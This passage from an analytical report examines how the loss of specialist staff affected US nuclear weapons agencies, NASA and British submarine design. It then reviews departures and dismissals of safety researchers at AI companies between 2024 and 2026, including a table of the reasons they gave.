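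Interviewees and survey respondents repeatedly complained about old buildings and poor computers, and Werber and colleagues judged that bad working conditions threatened retention. But they couldn't measure how many people had left because of those conditions. They interviewed only 27 people, barely covered the contractors who do most of the work, and did not always get the staffing data they requested from the agencies in time. Their study is therefore better evidence of managers' worries than of how fast people were leaving.

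The laboratories, meanwhile, were hiring on a scale not seen for decades. In *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs*, Ambrose (2024) reported from a conference that Los Alamos had hired 2,500 people in 2023 and grown by 5,000 in five years, while Livermore had grown by more than 3,000. The directors of Los Alamos and Sandia said that their departure rates had returned to historical levels after a difficult period, though neither gave a percentage. Civilian nuclear power plants also had trouble keeping staff, losing 15.6% of their security workers in 2022, during the wave of resignations that followed the pandemic.

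The whole enterprise had about 62,000 people by 2026, according to *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026), a study for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. That figure is more comparable to total employment at the eight sites, which was 62,500 in 1990 and 47,000 in 1998, than to the 2007 figure of 20,000, which counted only people working on weapons. The counts may differ somewhat in what they include, but the complex seems to be about as large as it was at the end of the Cold War.

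The workforce is far less experienced than it was in the 1990s. McAllister reported that 18% of staff could retire and more than half had spent less than five years at their site. In a workforce of constant size, about 13% of staff would have to leave each year to produce that many newcomers, but rapid growth can do so with few departures. If a laboratory grows from 9,000 people to 14,000 in five years, roughly as Los Alamos did, and loses 5% of its staff each year, about 7,000 of the original staff will remain, or half of the total.

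The earlier formula leaves out this side of retention. A team can keep nearly all its veterans and still become inexperienced, because each veteran now has more newcomers to teach. The harm may be smaller than it looks from the figures if some newcomers learned the trade at another site. It should also pass as they gain experience, if they stay.

Sandia's director saw a problem in people leaving disproportionately after three to seven years, about when they would have become fully useful. Each such departure hurts the laboratory more than losing a recruit in her first month, although both count as one departure in the records. The directors blamed housing, schools, crime and health care, none of which has much to do with the national commitment to deterrence. They did not publish exit interviews or similar evidence that would let others check their explanation.

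### Safety staff and the dismissals of 2025

NNSA has only about 2,000 employees, who oversee more than 60,000 contractor staff. Some NNSA employees are facility representatives, who watch what happens inside contractors' buildings. *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* (2025), a USA Today investigation reprinted by Press Enterprise, reports that qualified people held only 21% of these posts at Los Alamos in May 2022. The share was below a third at Y-12 and Pantex. At Pantex, where technicians take warheads apart, fully qualified staff held a quarter of the safety-system oversight posts.

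These figures are much worse than the 2% vacancy rate that GAO found among contractors in 2003, but the two measures differ. A post held by a trainee counts as filled under GAO's measure but not under the stricter one. The stricter measure is the better guide for safety work, as long as people have to qualify before they can do the job alone. It doesn't show why the posts lacked qualified staff. People may have left, perhaps for the laboratories, which often pay more than NNSA, or the agency may have created posts faster than it could train people for them.

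NNSA had begun to catch up by 2024, hiring a record number of people that year and reaching 2,000 staff. Early in 2025 the new Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Within weeks, more than 130 NNSA employees, about 6.5% of the staff, accepted an offer to resign. On the night of 13 February the government dismissed more than 300 others, roughly one in six.

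The government dismissed mainly probationary employees, whom it could remove most easily. Many had joined in the record year of 2024. Others had worked there longer and had recently been promoted. The agency's acting chief of defence nuclear safety was reportedly among those dismissed. The office that oversees Los Alamos lost its emergency preparedness manager, its radiation protection manager, a fire protection engineer and two facility representatives. After protests from members of Congress, the energy secretary reversed nearly all the dismissals within days.

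These dismissals and rehirings would hardly show in a yearly count of staff. McAllister, whose study NNSA paid for, put the number dismissed and rehired at about 350 and wrote that NNSA had felt no enduring effect from the cuts. NNSA said in 2025 that the reductions were manageable. Employees who spoke to USA Today described anxiety and suspicion in the months after the dismissals, but too little time has passed to know whether the people who returned will stay as long as they would have otherwise. The agency asked for 2,003 staff in 2026, about the number it had before the cuts and 15% below the 2,369 it had judged necessary in a 2020 study.

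The resignations may have done more harm than the dismissals, because the people who resigned did not come back. They included the director of the uranium enrichment programme and a senior official responsible for expanding production of plutonium cores. One anonymous employee said that many of those who took the offer were among the agency's best, with the best prospects in private industry. This is one person's impression, but it is what one would expect when an employer offers everyone the same terms to leave. The count of 130 does not reflect differences in seniority or ability.

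A hiring freeze followed, with exceptions for some critical posts, and kept NNSA from hiring that year's graduates of its own fellowship programme. Nearly two-thirds of earlier fellows had gone on to nuclear work. NNSA's departures will not include the 2025 graduates who found other jobs, or students who heard about the dismissals and never applied. Something similar had happened by 1998, when the commission spoke to students and placement officers at universities where the sites had once recruited successfully. It found that after years of little hiring, most engineering and computing undergraduates no longer knew much about the laboratories and plants.

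## Case histories of lost expertise

Personnel records rarely show whether anything became more dangerous after specialists left. Accident investigators have tried to answer that question for the US Air Force's nuclear weapons and NASA's space shuttle. Auditors and researchers have also studied two projects that ran late after a long break in the work: an attempt to remake Fogbank, a secret warhead material, and the design of Britain's Astute submarines. In all four cases, some of the steps between the neglect of expertise and the problems that followed are well documented, while others are mostly inferred.

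### Six warheads on the wrong flight

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew thought the missiles were unarmed. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the two bases, and staff at Minot were supposed to remove the warheads first.

The bomber was to carry two racks of six missiles each, and staff at Minot replaced one of the scheduled racks with another whose parts were closer to expiry. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used every day, so the crews fetched a rack that still had its warheads. The team that opened the storage building should have checked every missile, and the towing team, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew should each have checked again, but none of them did. A towing team at Barksdale later followed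 the procedure and found the warheads.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), written by a task force under the retired general Larry Welch, described how crews had gradually relaxed these safeguards. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but to save time the towing team had started hooking up the trailer before the check was finished. Crews had once marked racks of unarmed missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but at Minot the only marking left was a sheet of paper somewhere on the rack. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers whenever bomber weapons changed hands, although it still required one for the warheads of land-based missiles.

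The crews may have known the rules and ignored them, which would be a failure of discipline rather than expertise. But when the task force interviewed other crews, it found widespread confusion about the rules. Some did not think that "verify" the payload meant looking at it. This suggests that some understanding had been lost as well. However, the team at Barksdale, which belonged to the same bomber force and had the same leaders and the same neglect, did the check correctly.

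### A career to avoid

People can lose skills through lack of practice even if they stay in their jobs. Air Force bomber crews, for example, had less and less practice with nuclear weapons. In 1992 the Air Force dissolved Strategic Air Command, which had run its bombers and land-based missiles, and gave the bombers to a new command dominated by fighter pilots. That year a B-52 crew in training flew 12 missions, 10 of them nuclear. By 2006 new crews commonly reached their units qualified only for conventional bombing. B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers told the Defense Science Board that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission.

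Others had reason to leave nuclear work altogether, or never to take it up. In 2008 the defence secretary appointed a second task force, led by James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary. By then the Air Force had also discovered that in 2006 it had sent Taiwan four sensitive nuclear missile parts instead of helicopter batteries. The task force's *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes how the Air Force had come to devalue its nuclear mission and the people who performed it.

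Promotions are the best evidence that the US Air Force undervalued nuclear expertise. Between 2000 and 2007, promotion rates for bomber navigators with nuclear experience were 4% to 14% below the Air Force average at three senior ranks, and 1% to 14% below those of navigators without it. Promotion boards could see who had deployed overseas, so commanders encouraged people in nuclear jobs to volunteer for deployments. Officers who started in missiles spent the rest of their careers in space operations, which left few mid-career officers who knew missiles well. At US Strategic Command, which would direct the country's nuclear forces in a war, the most senior officer who worked on nuclear matters every day held a rank equivalent to lieutenant colonel.

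Schlesinger's task force also found that the average nuclear experience of Air Force inspectors had fallen from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 in 2007. Inspectors had failed to notice that crews were cutting corners with cruise missiles, so this finding is the closest either inquiry came to linking lost expertise directly with the Minot flight. But inspectors gave 72 hours' warning even of "no-notice" visits and tested only parts of a unit's work, so more experienced people might have missed the problem too.

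Neither task force counted how many able officers had avoided nuclear jobs because of poor career prospects. Both inferred that this was happening from promotion rates and from what officers told them. The Air Force had also abolished many of the jobs. One unit that maintained nuclear weapons went from 94 posts to 33, partly because the service had retired a weapon. Schlesinger and his colleagues wanted a stronger, better-funded nuclear force, so they had some reason to emphasise neglect.

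The 2008 reports were written with hindsight, but their account is more convincing because others had predicted the problem. In 1995 an official advisory committee found that bomber units were still highly competent, but warned that their pool of nuclear experience would not last unless the Air Force deliberately renewed it. Three years later, a Defense Science Board task force warned that the best people would have little incentive to enter the field.

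During the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, NNSA departed from the agreed tests to meet its deadline, and the Air Force officer overseeing the work did not warn his superiors. Air Force officials told GAO that he lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job (*Nuclear Weapons*, 2009). The Air Force objected only when NNSA had finished most of its tests and was preparing for full production. It then had to ask for more tests, which were due to finish after all the refurbished bombs had returned to the stockpile.

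### Burnout in the missile force

In 2008 the land-based missile force seemed in better shape than the bomber force. Its units had no conventional mission to distract them, and the Defense Science Board found them still tightly focused on their work. But in January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force eventually implicated about 90 officers, close to half of the base's launch crews.

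The pass mark was 90%, and many of these officers could probably have reached it honestly. But commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers believed they needed 100% every time. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, visited the missile bases and described a climate of fear. A few months earlier, the Associated Press had reported on an unpublished RAND study in which missile crews described exhaustion and burnout. The sample was small, but the complaints matched what James heard.

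The scandal shows that even a unit devoted entirely to nuclear work can be a miserable place for a career. It is weaker evidence of lost skill. Air Force leaders maintained that other checks showed the crews could still do their jobs, and the cheating seems to have had more to do with how managers used the tests than with what officers knew. Still, punishing every small error makes it hard to find out who needs more training.

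### Safety staff whom managers could ignore

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and damaged the heat protection on the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

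NASA's safety staff had long been weak. After an earlier shuttle, Challenger, exploded in 1986, a presidential commission described a "silent safety" system that lacked people, money, independence and authority. It recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up an office at its headquarters, but safety staff at its field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Congressional auditors objected to this arrangement in 1990, but NASA had not changed it by the time of Columbia's final flight.

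In 1996 NASA handed most of the shuttle's operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, and gave up tens of thousands of compulsory government inspections and much of its responsibility for safety. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, and less experienced ones replaced them. The board described "vast reductions" in NASA's own safety expertise. IFPTE, a union representing more than 5,000 of NASA's engineers and technical staff, saw this finding as indirect support for its campaign against outsourcing.

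If the cuts caused the harm, they took years to do so. In November 1996 NASA's outside safety advisers found that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. By 1999, after several close calls, another team was warning that the shuttle programme treated past success as a reason to accept more risk, and that its safety staff were not independent enough. The first group may have missed the danger, or the programme may still have been relying on experienced people who had not yet left.

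A shortage of experts does not explain what happened during Columbia's last flight. NASA assembled a team of engineers to assess the foam strike, and the board judged that the team was well led and had the right expertise. But the team had an unclear remit and almost no direct contact with the managers running the mission, which the board called the most compelling reason for the poor communication. Managers also called off requests for satellite images that might have shown the damage.

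NASA still had engineers who could recognise the problem, but they could not get managers to take it seriously. In Gailmard and Patty's model, experts who lose their influence eventually leave, but at NASA their knowledge was already of little use while they were still there. The board documented how NASA funded its safety offices, the transfer of work to the contractor and the poor communication during the flight, but it had to infer that a larger and more independent safety staff would have stopped NASA from accepting foam strikes for years. That seems likely, but the cuts cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1986 commission had found a similar silence about safety problems a decade before the deepest cuts.

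### Making Fogbank again

A country can lose expertise without anyone looking down on the work. The United States forgot how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant made Fogbank in the 1980s and later dismantled the production line, except for a small pilot plant. When NNSA began planning to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it needed to make more. GAO found that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left.

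NNSA recognised the risk. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material in case Fogbank proved too difficult. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA interrupted the pilot work because it had spent the money on other warheads. It also dropped the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests and partly because NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again.

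In March 2007 staff discovered that the final batches of Fogbank were faulty. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problem cost $69 million. About $22 million of this went on fixing production and $23 million on the substitute. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining technicians' skills while they had nothing to assemble.

According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article from the Los Alamos laboratory, the faulty batches lacked an impurity that the warhead needed. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the material they made was purer than before. They then had to change the process to put the impurity back.

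It isn't clear that any of the Fogbank veterans knew the impurity mattered, though the loss is often explained by their retiring with what they knew. Rehiring them would certainly have helped, but if they didn't know about the impurity's role, it would not have been enough. If the old production line had kept running, it would have gone on making good Fogbank whether or not anyone understood why.

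NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it accepted that retirements had made the job harder, but said any new process for such a complex material would have had problems. It also claimed the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center argued that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of expertise. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also thought NNSA had managed production badly.

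Both explanations are probably right. NNSA needed two years of practice because it had lost its experienced staff, but it opened the plant late and had only one. A better-run project might have avoided any delay despite the lost expertise. But some of the poor management may have come from inexperience. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and prepare the equipment.

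NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* complains that people used the loss of Fogbank to justify designing new warheads, when the old ones needed only a determined effort to make the material again. NukeWatch campaigns against nuclear weapons, but its complaint illustrates Spinardi's point that claims about irreplaceable knowledge often serve someone's interests.

### Why instructions are not enough

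Fogbank fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 argument that bomb-making depends partly on knowledge nobody has written down. Their evidence included how long other countries took to build a bomb after the United States. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union took about four, although the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it a detailed description of the American design. Britain took about five, even with several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. If the hard part were learning a set of facts, both countries should have been much faster than the United States.

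The delay may have had other causes. Both countries were recovering from war, and both had to build an industry to produce plutonium before they could test anything. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised that such factors make it hard to measure the role of tacit knowledge from dates alone. They also relied on interviews with designers, who described the judgement needed to tell when a computer model had left out something important.

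The same history is also reassuring, because the Soviet and British teams succeeded, and so did the people who remade Fogbank. It seems that a determined organisation can usually rebuild tacit knowledge, given enough money and time. A gap that nobody knows about is harder to plan for. NNSA knew from the start that it would have to relearn the process, but it did not know that the warhead needed the impurity.

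### A gap in submarine design

Britain did most of the design work for its Vanguard nuclear-missile submarines in the 1980s but did not sign a contract for its next class, the Astute attack submarines, until 1997. In between, the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness shed most of its workforce, and many experienced designers retired or found other work. Those who remained had not designed a complete submarine for years.

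The first Astute submarine entered service in 2010, five years late, and the cost of the first three boats rose by more than £1 billion. In 2003 the shipyard's owner, BAE Systems, brought in help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept its submarine designers busy. RAND researchers who later reviewed the programme for the Ministry of Defence blamed much of the trouble on the gap in design work.

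RAND found other causes of Astute's delay. The ministry had cut its own technical staff and passed most of the responsibility for the design to the contractor, so when the contractor struggled, few people in government could see how badly. The designers had not mastered their new three-dimensional design software. The fixed-price contract was also based on an underestimate of how difficult the work would be. A team whose work had not been interrupted might therefore have been late as well, though probably not by five years. RAND compared Astute with other submarine programmes but could not observe the same shipyard without the gap.

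Britain's submarine designers lost practice because they had nothing to design. They did not obviously suffer from low status, since Britain still depended on submarines for its nuclear deterrent and nobody told the people at Barrow that the navy no longer mattered. Better promotion prospects might have kept more officers in the Air Force's nuclear jobs, but they would have done little for a designer with no submarine to work on.

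### The programmes that nobody investigated

All of these cases became known because something went wrong, so readers of inquiry reports will tend to overestimate the danger of losing experts.

Suppose that 40 of 100 hazardous programmes lose many of their specialists, and four of those 40 have a serious accident. Of the 60 that keep their specialists, three have one. The useful comparison is between the accident rates, which are 10% for the programmes that lost specialists and 5% for the others. In this invented example, losing specialists doubles the risk, but 36 of the 40 programmes still have no serious accident. Four of the seven inquiries would find that expertise had declined, which might lead a reader to conclude that lost expertise causes most accidents. If six of the other 60 programmes had accidents instead of three, the risk would be 10% in both groups and the loss would make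 no difference, but four of the ten inquiries would still find that expertise had declined.

Investigators also tend to find neglect when they look for it. Almost every American defence and space agency had its budget cut after the Cold War, so an investigator working backwards from any accident in the following decade would have found staff reductions somewhere.

The US nuclear stockpile is the best-known case in which people feared a loss of expertise but no measurable harm followed. As the designers who had carried out nuclear tests retired, many people doubted that their successors could vouch for the weapons. Since the mid-1990s the laboratory directors have reported every year on whether they need a nuclear test to be sure that the weapons work, and for more than 25 years they consistently reported that they did not. This offers some reassurance, but the people making the judgement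 are those whose expertise is in question, and nobody can check whether they are right without a test. The government also spent billions of dollars on computers and experiments to make up for the lack of tests, so the case provides little evidence about what happens when an organisation loses experts and does nothing.

A fairer comparison would be the Navy's Strategic Systems Programs, a similar organisation that kept its specialists over the same period. It is responsible for the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The Defense Science Board found it "virtually unchanged" since the Cold War, with a rear admiral still in charge, and recommended it as a model for the Air Force. Senior attention to nuclear matters had fallen almost as much at Navy headquarters as at Air Force headquarters. This suggests that a dedicated organisation with stable work can protect its expertise even when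 senior leaders lose interest.

Naval Reactors, which oversees the nuclear reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers, is more stable still. Its director serves for eight years, and it has never had a reactor accident. The Columbia investigators cited it as an example of how to manage high risks. Yet in 2014, the year of the Malmstrom scandal, the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina. Since cheating also happened in such a stable organization, the missile officers' cheating is poor evidence that neglect was to blame.

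The Navy also had the advantage that its missile submarines existed to carry nuclear weapons, while commanders wanted the Air Force's B-52s for wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Air Force might have lost much of its nuclear expertise even with a stable organisation and admired leaders, because its bomber crews had other work to do.

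## Departures from safety teams at AI companies

Auditors could ask the nuclear weapons sites how many critically skilled people they employed, how many had left and how many they had hired. No AI company appears to publish such figures for its safety staff. The evidence on departures comes mostly from resignation posts, essays and news reports, which have an advantage over personnel records because people who leave often explain why. But some of the best-known leavers did not work on safety, and some safety specialists were dismissed.

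### The end of Superalignment

In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team that would look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Such research needs a lot of computing power because researchers must train and test models to see whether their methods work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

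Leike publicly explained his resignation from OpenAI, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

According to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, the New Yorker later found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI had promised 20%, but whether it broke that pledge depends partly on what total the 20% referred to and on how soon the team was supposed to get it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

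OpenAI had the computing power and used it for other things, so the safety team could reasonably take the shortage as a sign of how much the company's leaders valued its work. Staff at a weapons laboratory can attribute a shortage to Congress instead of their own leaders.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave the closest figure to a departure rate. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the long-term dangers of AI and that only about 16 were left by August. Besides the team's two leaders, those who left included John Schulman, another OpenAI founder, and seven other named researchers. Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up", that safety staff were losing influence, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish.

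The loss of 14 out of 30 people within a year is too large to put down to bad luck. If a quarter of such staff normally left every year, which would already be a high rate, and each decided independently, the chance of losing 14 or more would be less than 1%. But people don't decide independently, especially after their leaders have resigned, so the count is evidence of a shared cause but gives little indication of what it was.

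The figures are also one former employee's estimate. Kokotajlo may have defined safety work differently from OpenAI, and he gave no departure rate for the rest of the company over the same months. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. Some prominent researchers outside the company, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought fears of human extinction were overblown, so they would presumably see less harm in these departures than Kokotajlo did. But safety research had produced some of the best methods of controlling existing models.

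### Teams that did not last

OpenAI's safety staff had less reason than weapons staff to fear a budget cut, but their teams were unstable. In December 2023 the company set up a Preparedness team to assess whether its models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction. In July 2024 it moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role within a year and became an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. He had not written code for 11 years and wanted to start again.

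An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that several teams now shared the preparedness work under a single committee. Its leaders would serve one-year terms, which OpenAI thought would balance continuity with fresh views. In May 2024, OpenAI had created another committee to advise its board on safety, which included Altman and five other senior staff. By April 2025, three of those five had left the company or changed roles.

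Mądry and Candela both changed jobs within OpenAI, so a count of resignations would not include them. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If that one person's opinion is right, Mądry's transfer may have mattered more than several resignations did.

Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he led a team working on policies to help the company and society at large with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Brundage wrote that no company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. He gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving, and he expected more influence and independence at a non-profit.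 The parting seems to have been friendly, since OpenAI offered to support his new work. OpenAI then disbanded his team and divided its work among other departments.

Rosie Campbell also expected to do more good from outside. In her resignation message, reported in TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she added that the culture had changed since many important colleagues left. Earlier departures therefore seem to have contributed to hers. In this way, a team can lose people faster than it would from the original grievance alone.

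In February 2026, CNN cited a report by the news site Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded a third group, the Mission Alignment team. OpenAI did not immediately reply to CNN. The company had created the team in 2024 to promote its goal of making AGI benefit everyone. The end of this team is weaker evidence of lost safety expertise than the end of Superalignment, because Mission Alignment promoted a goal rather than testing models, and its members may have stayed at OpenAI in other jobs.

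The three teams at OpenAI disappeared in less than two years, while the company's revenue was growing quickly. Programme stability evidently depends on more than money. A researcher there could be confident that the company would survive and still doubt that her team would exist the following year.

### People who did not choose to leave

In the same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive. She had opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce pornographic content. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee and told the Journal that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false".

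A larger dispute followed in the autumn, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had been working to keep AI models' reasoning readable, according to the Journal's account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Many recent models write out their reasoning as they work on a problem, which lets people check what the model is doing. Balesni and others wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning would be hidden.

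OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to talk to him. A week later OpenAI fired all three. The company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising safety concerns. The researchers denied sharing any secrets and complained that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denied passing confidential information to reporters.

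Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The dismissals are not voluntary turnover, but they may affect whether others stay. Korbak, who has an obvious interest in the dispute, reported hearing from former colleagues who were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. If he is right, staff who disagree with OpenAI have lost the option of staying and objecting, one of Hirschman's alternatives to leaving.

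David Robinson left OpenAI by choice in October 2026. He had worked there for about three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes occasional failures inevitable, and that they will become more serious as models become more capable.

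OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had held one back in September, halting the release of its new GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. So at least some safety staff could still influence an important decision a few weeks before Robinson resigned. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* also mentions the earlier exit of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's safety chief, but gives no reason for it.

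### Departures from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the company presents itself as the more careful of the two. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no specific reason for leaving. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been in charge of overall safety or its broader safeguards.

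Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report that ETV Bharat published as *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press.

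Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. He also left the industry altogether. His resignation left Anthropic with one fewer researcher but took nobody away from safety work, unless his warning persuaded others to leave or stay away.

He complained that safety research at both companies could not keep up under such competitive pressure. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not dismiss the research as fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models behave as people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent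 AI safe. But he thought the company was trying its best, and he stayed.

The two men apparently agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Fear of the technology can drive someone out of an AI company, but it can also be why a safety researcher joins one and stays. Surveying staff only on how worried they are would therefore be a poor way to predict who is about to resign.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before publishing *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* on 11 September 2026. He was staying in the field and moving to METR, a non-profit evaluator, where he wanted to show that outsiders could check what AI companies were doing. He did not single out Anthropic in the essay, but argued that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety.

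Shaya Zarkesh quit at about the same time. He had led a team that built research infrastructure, so he was not safety staff either. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he explained that he had come to doubt that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He thought the company had accelerated the AI race and was too distrustful of its competitors to cooperate with them. He also remarked that "not many people leave Anthropic". This is one former employee's impression, but he had no obvious reason to flatter a company he was criticising.

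### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

There is much less evidence about other companies. Alex Turner spent more than two years on alignment at Google DeepMind and announced his resignation in July 2026, after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that he had first gathered support from more than 250 employees for a petition and sent the company's leaders a 25-page alternative. He left because he thought the contract put no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google replied that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and also opposed autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

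Turner tried to change a decision and resigned when he failed. His resignation had little to do with whether Google valued his research. A company could give its alignment team all the money and computing power it asked for and still lose people like Turner over a contract.

Two xAI founders quit within 24 hours in February 2026, leaving only half of the original founders at the company. At least five other employees announced that week that they were leaving. CNN did not identify any of them as safety staff, and the founders' reasons were unclear. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, attributed some departures to a reorganisation that had "required parting ways with some people", so several may not have been voluntary. The company was also facing a scandal because its chatbot had generated sexual images of women and children, but that does not show that anyone left because of it.

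The Journal's article about the dismissals at OpenAI identifies Joshua Saxe as a former technical lead for AI security at Meta, but does not give the date of his departure or the reason for it. Meta comes up more often as the company that researchers leave other employers to join.

### The reasons people gave

The table sorts the reasons 12 people gave for resigning into a few broad types. Each date is when the person left or when the resignation became public. Sharma's reason is blank because he did not give one.

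| Date | Person | Employer and work | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance | Low priority for safety |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI, safety | Low priority for safety; lack of resources |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI, AGI policy | Limits on publishing; better place to do the same work |
| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, safety | Better place to do the same work |
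| January 2025 | Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety | Low priority for safety |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, safety | |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, other research | Disagreement with company policy |
| July 2026 | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, safety | Disagreement with company policy |
| September 2026 | Joe Benton | Anthropic, safety | Low priority for safety; better place to do the same work |
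| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining | Low priority for safety |
| October 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI, safety | Low priority for safety |
| November 2026 | Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, infrastructure | Disagreement with company policy |

Zoë Hitzig objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising because people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses and relationships without expecting anyone to profit from it. Steven Adler, whose departure Fortune (2025) reported, thought AI companies were taking a risky gamble with humanity's future.

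Half of the 12 complained that safety had too low a priority, but the complaint changed over time. In 2024 Leike and Kokotajlo mainly criticised OpenAI. By 2026 Benton and Coxon were criticising a race between companies, which no single employer could end by treating its safety team better. Some complaints are hard to categorise. Campbell's remark about the changed culture, for instance, could count as low priority for safety or as the loss of colleagues she valued.

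None of the 12 gave money or burnout as a reason, but the table can't show how common each reason is among everyone who left. Someone who takes a higher salary elsewhere has no reason to write an essay about it, and editors would have little reason to publish one. People also tend to keep burnout private. OpenAI had made some employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, which became a scandal in May 2024, so people who left earlier may have had complaints they could not make public.

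The reasons people gave publicly still show that disputes over influence, publishing and company policy can be enough to make a safety specialist leave, even in a field with plenty of money. Several of these people gave up well-paid jobs and criticised powerful employers by name, which makes it hard to believe they were all looking for excuses.

### Rivals and pay

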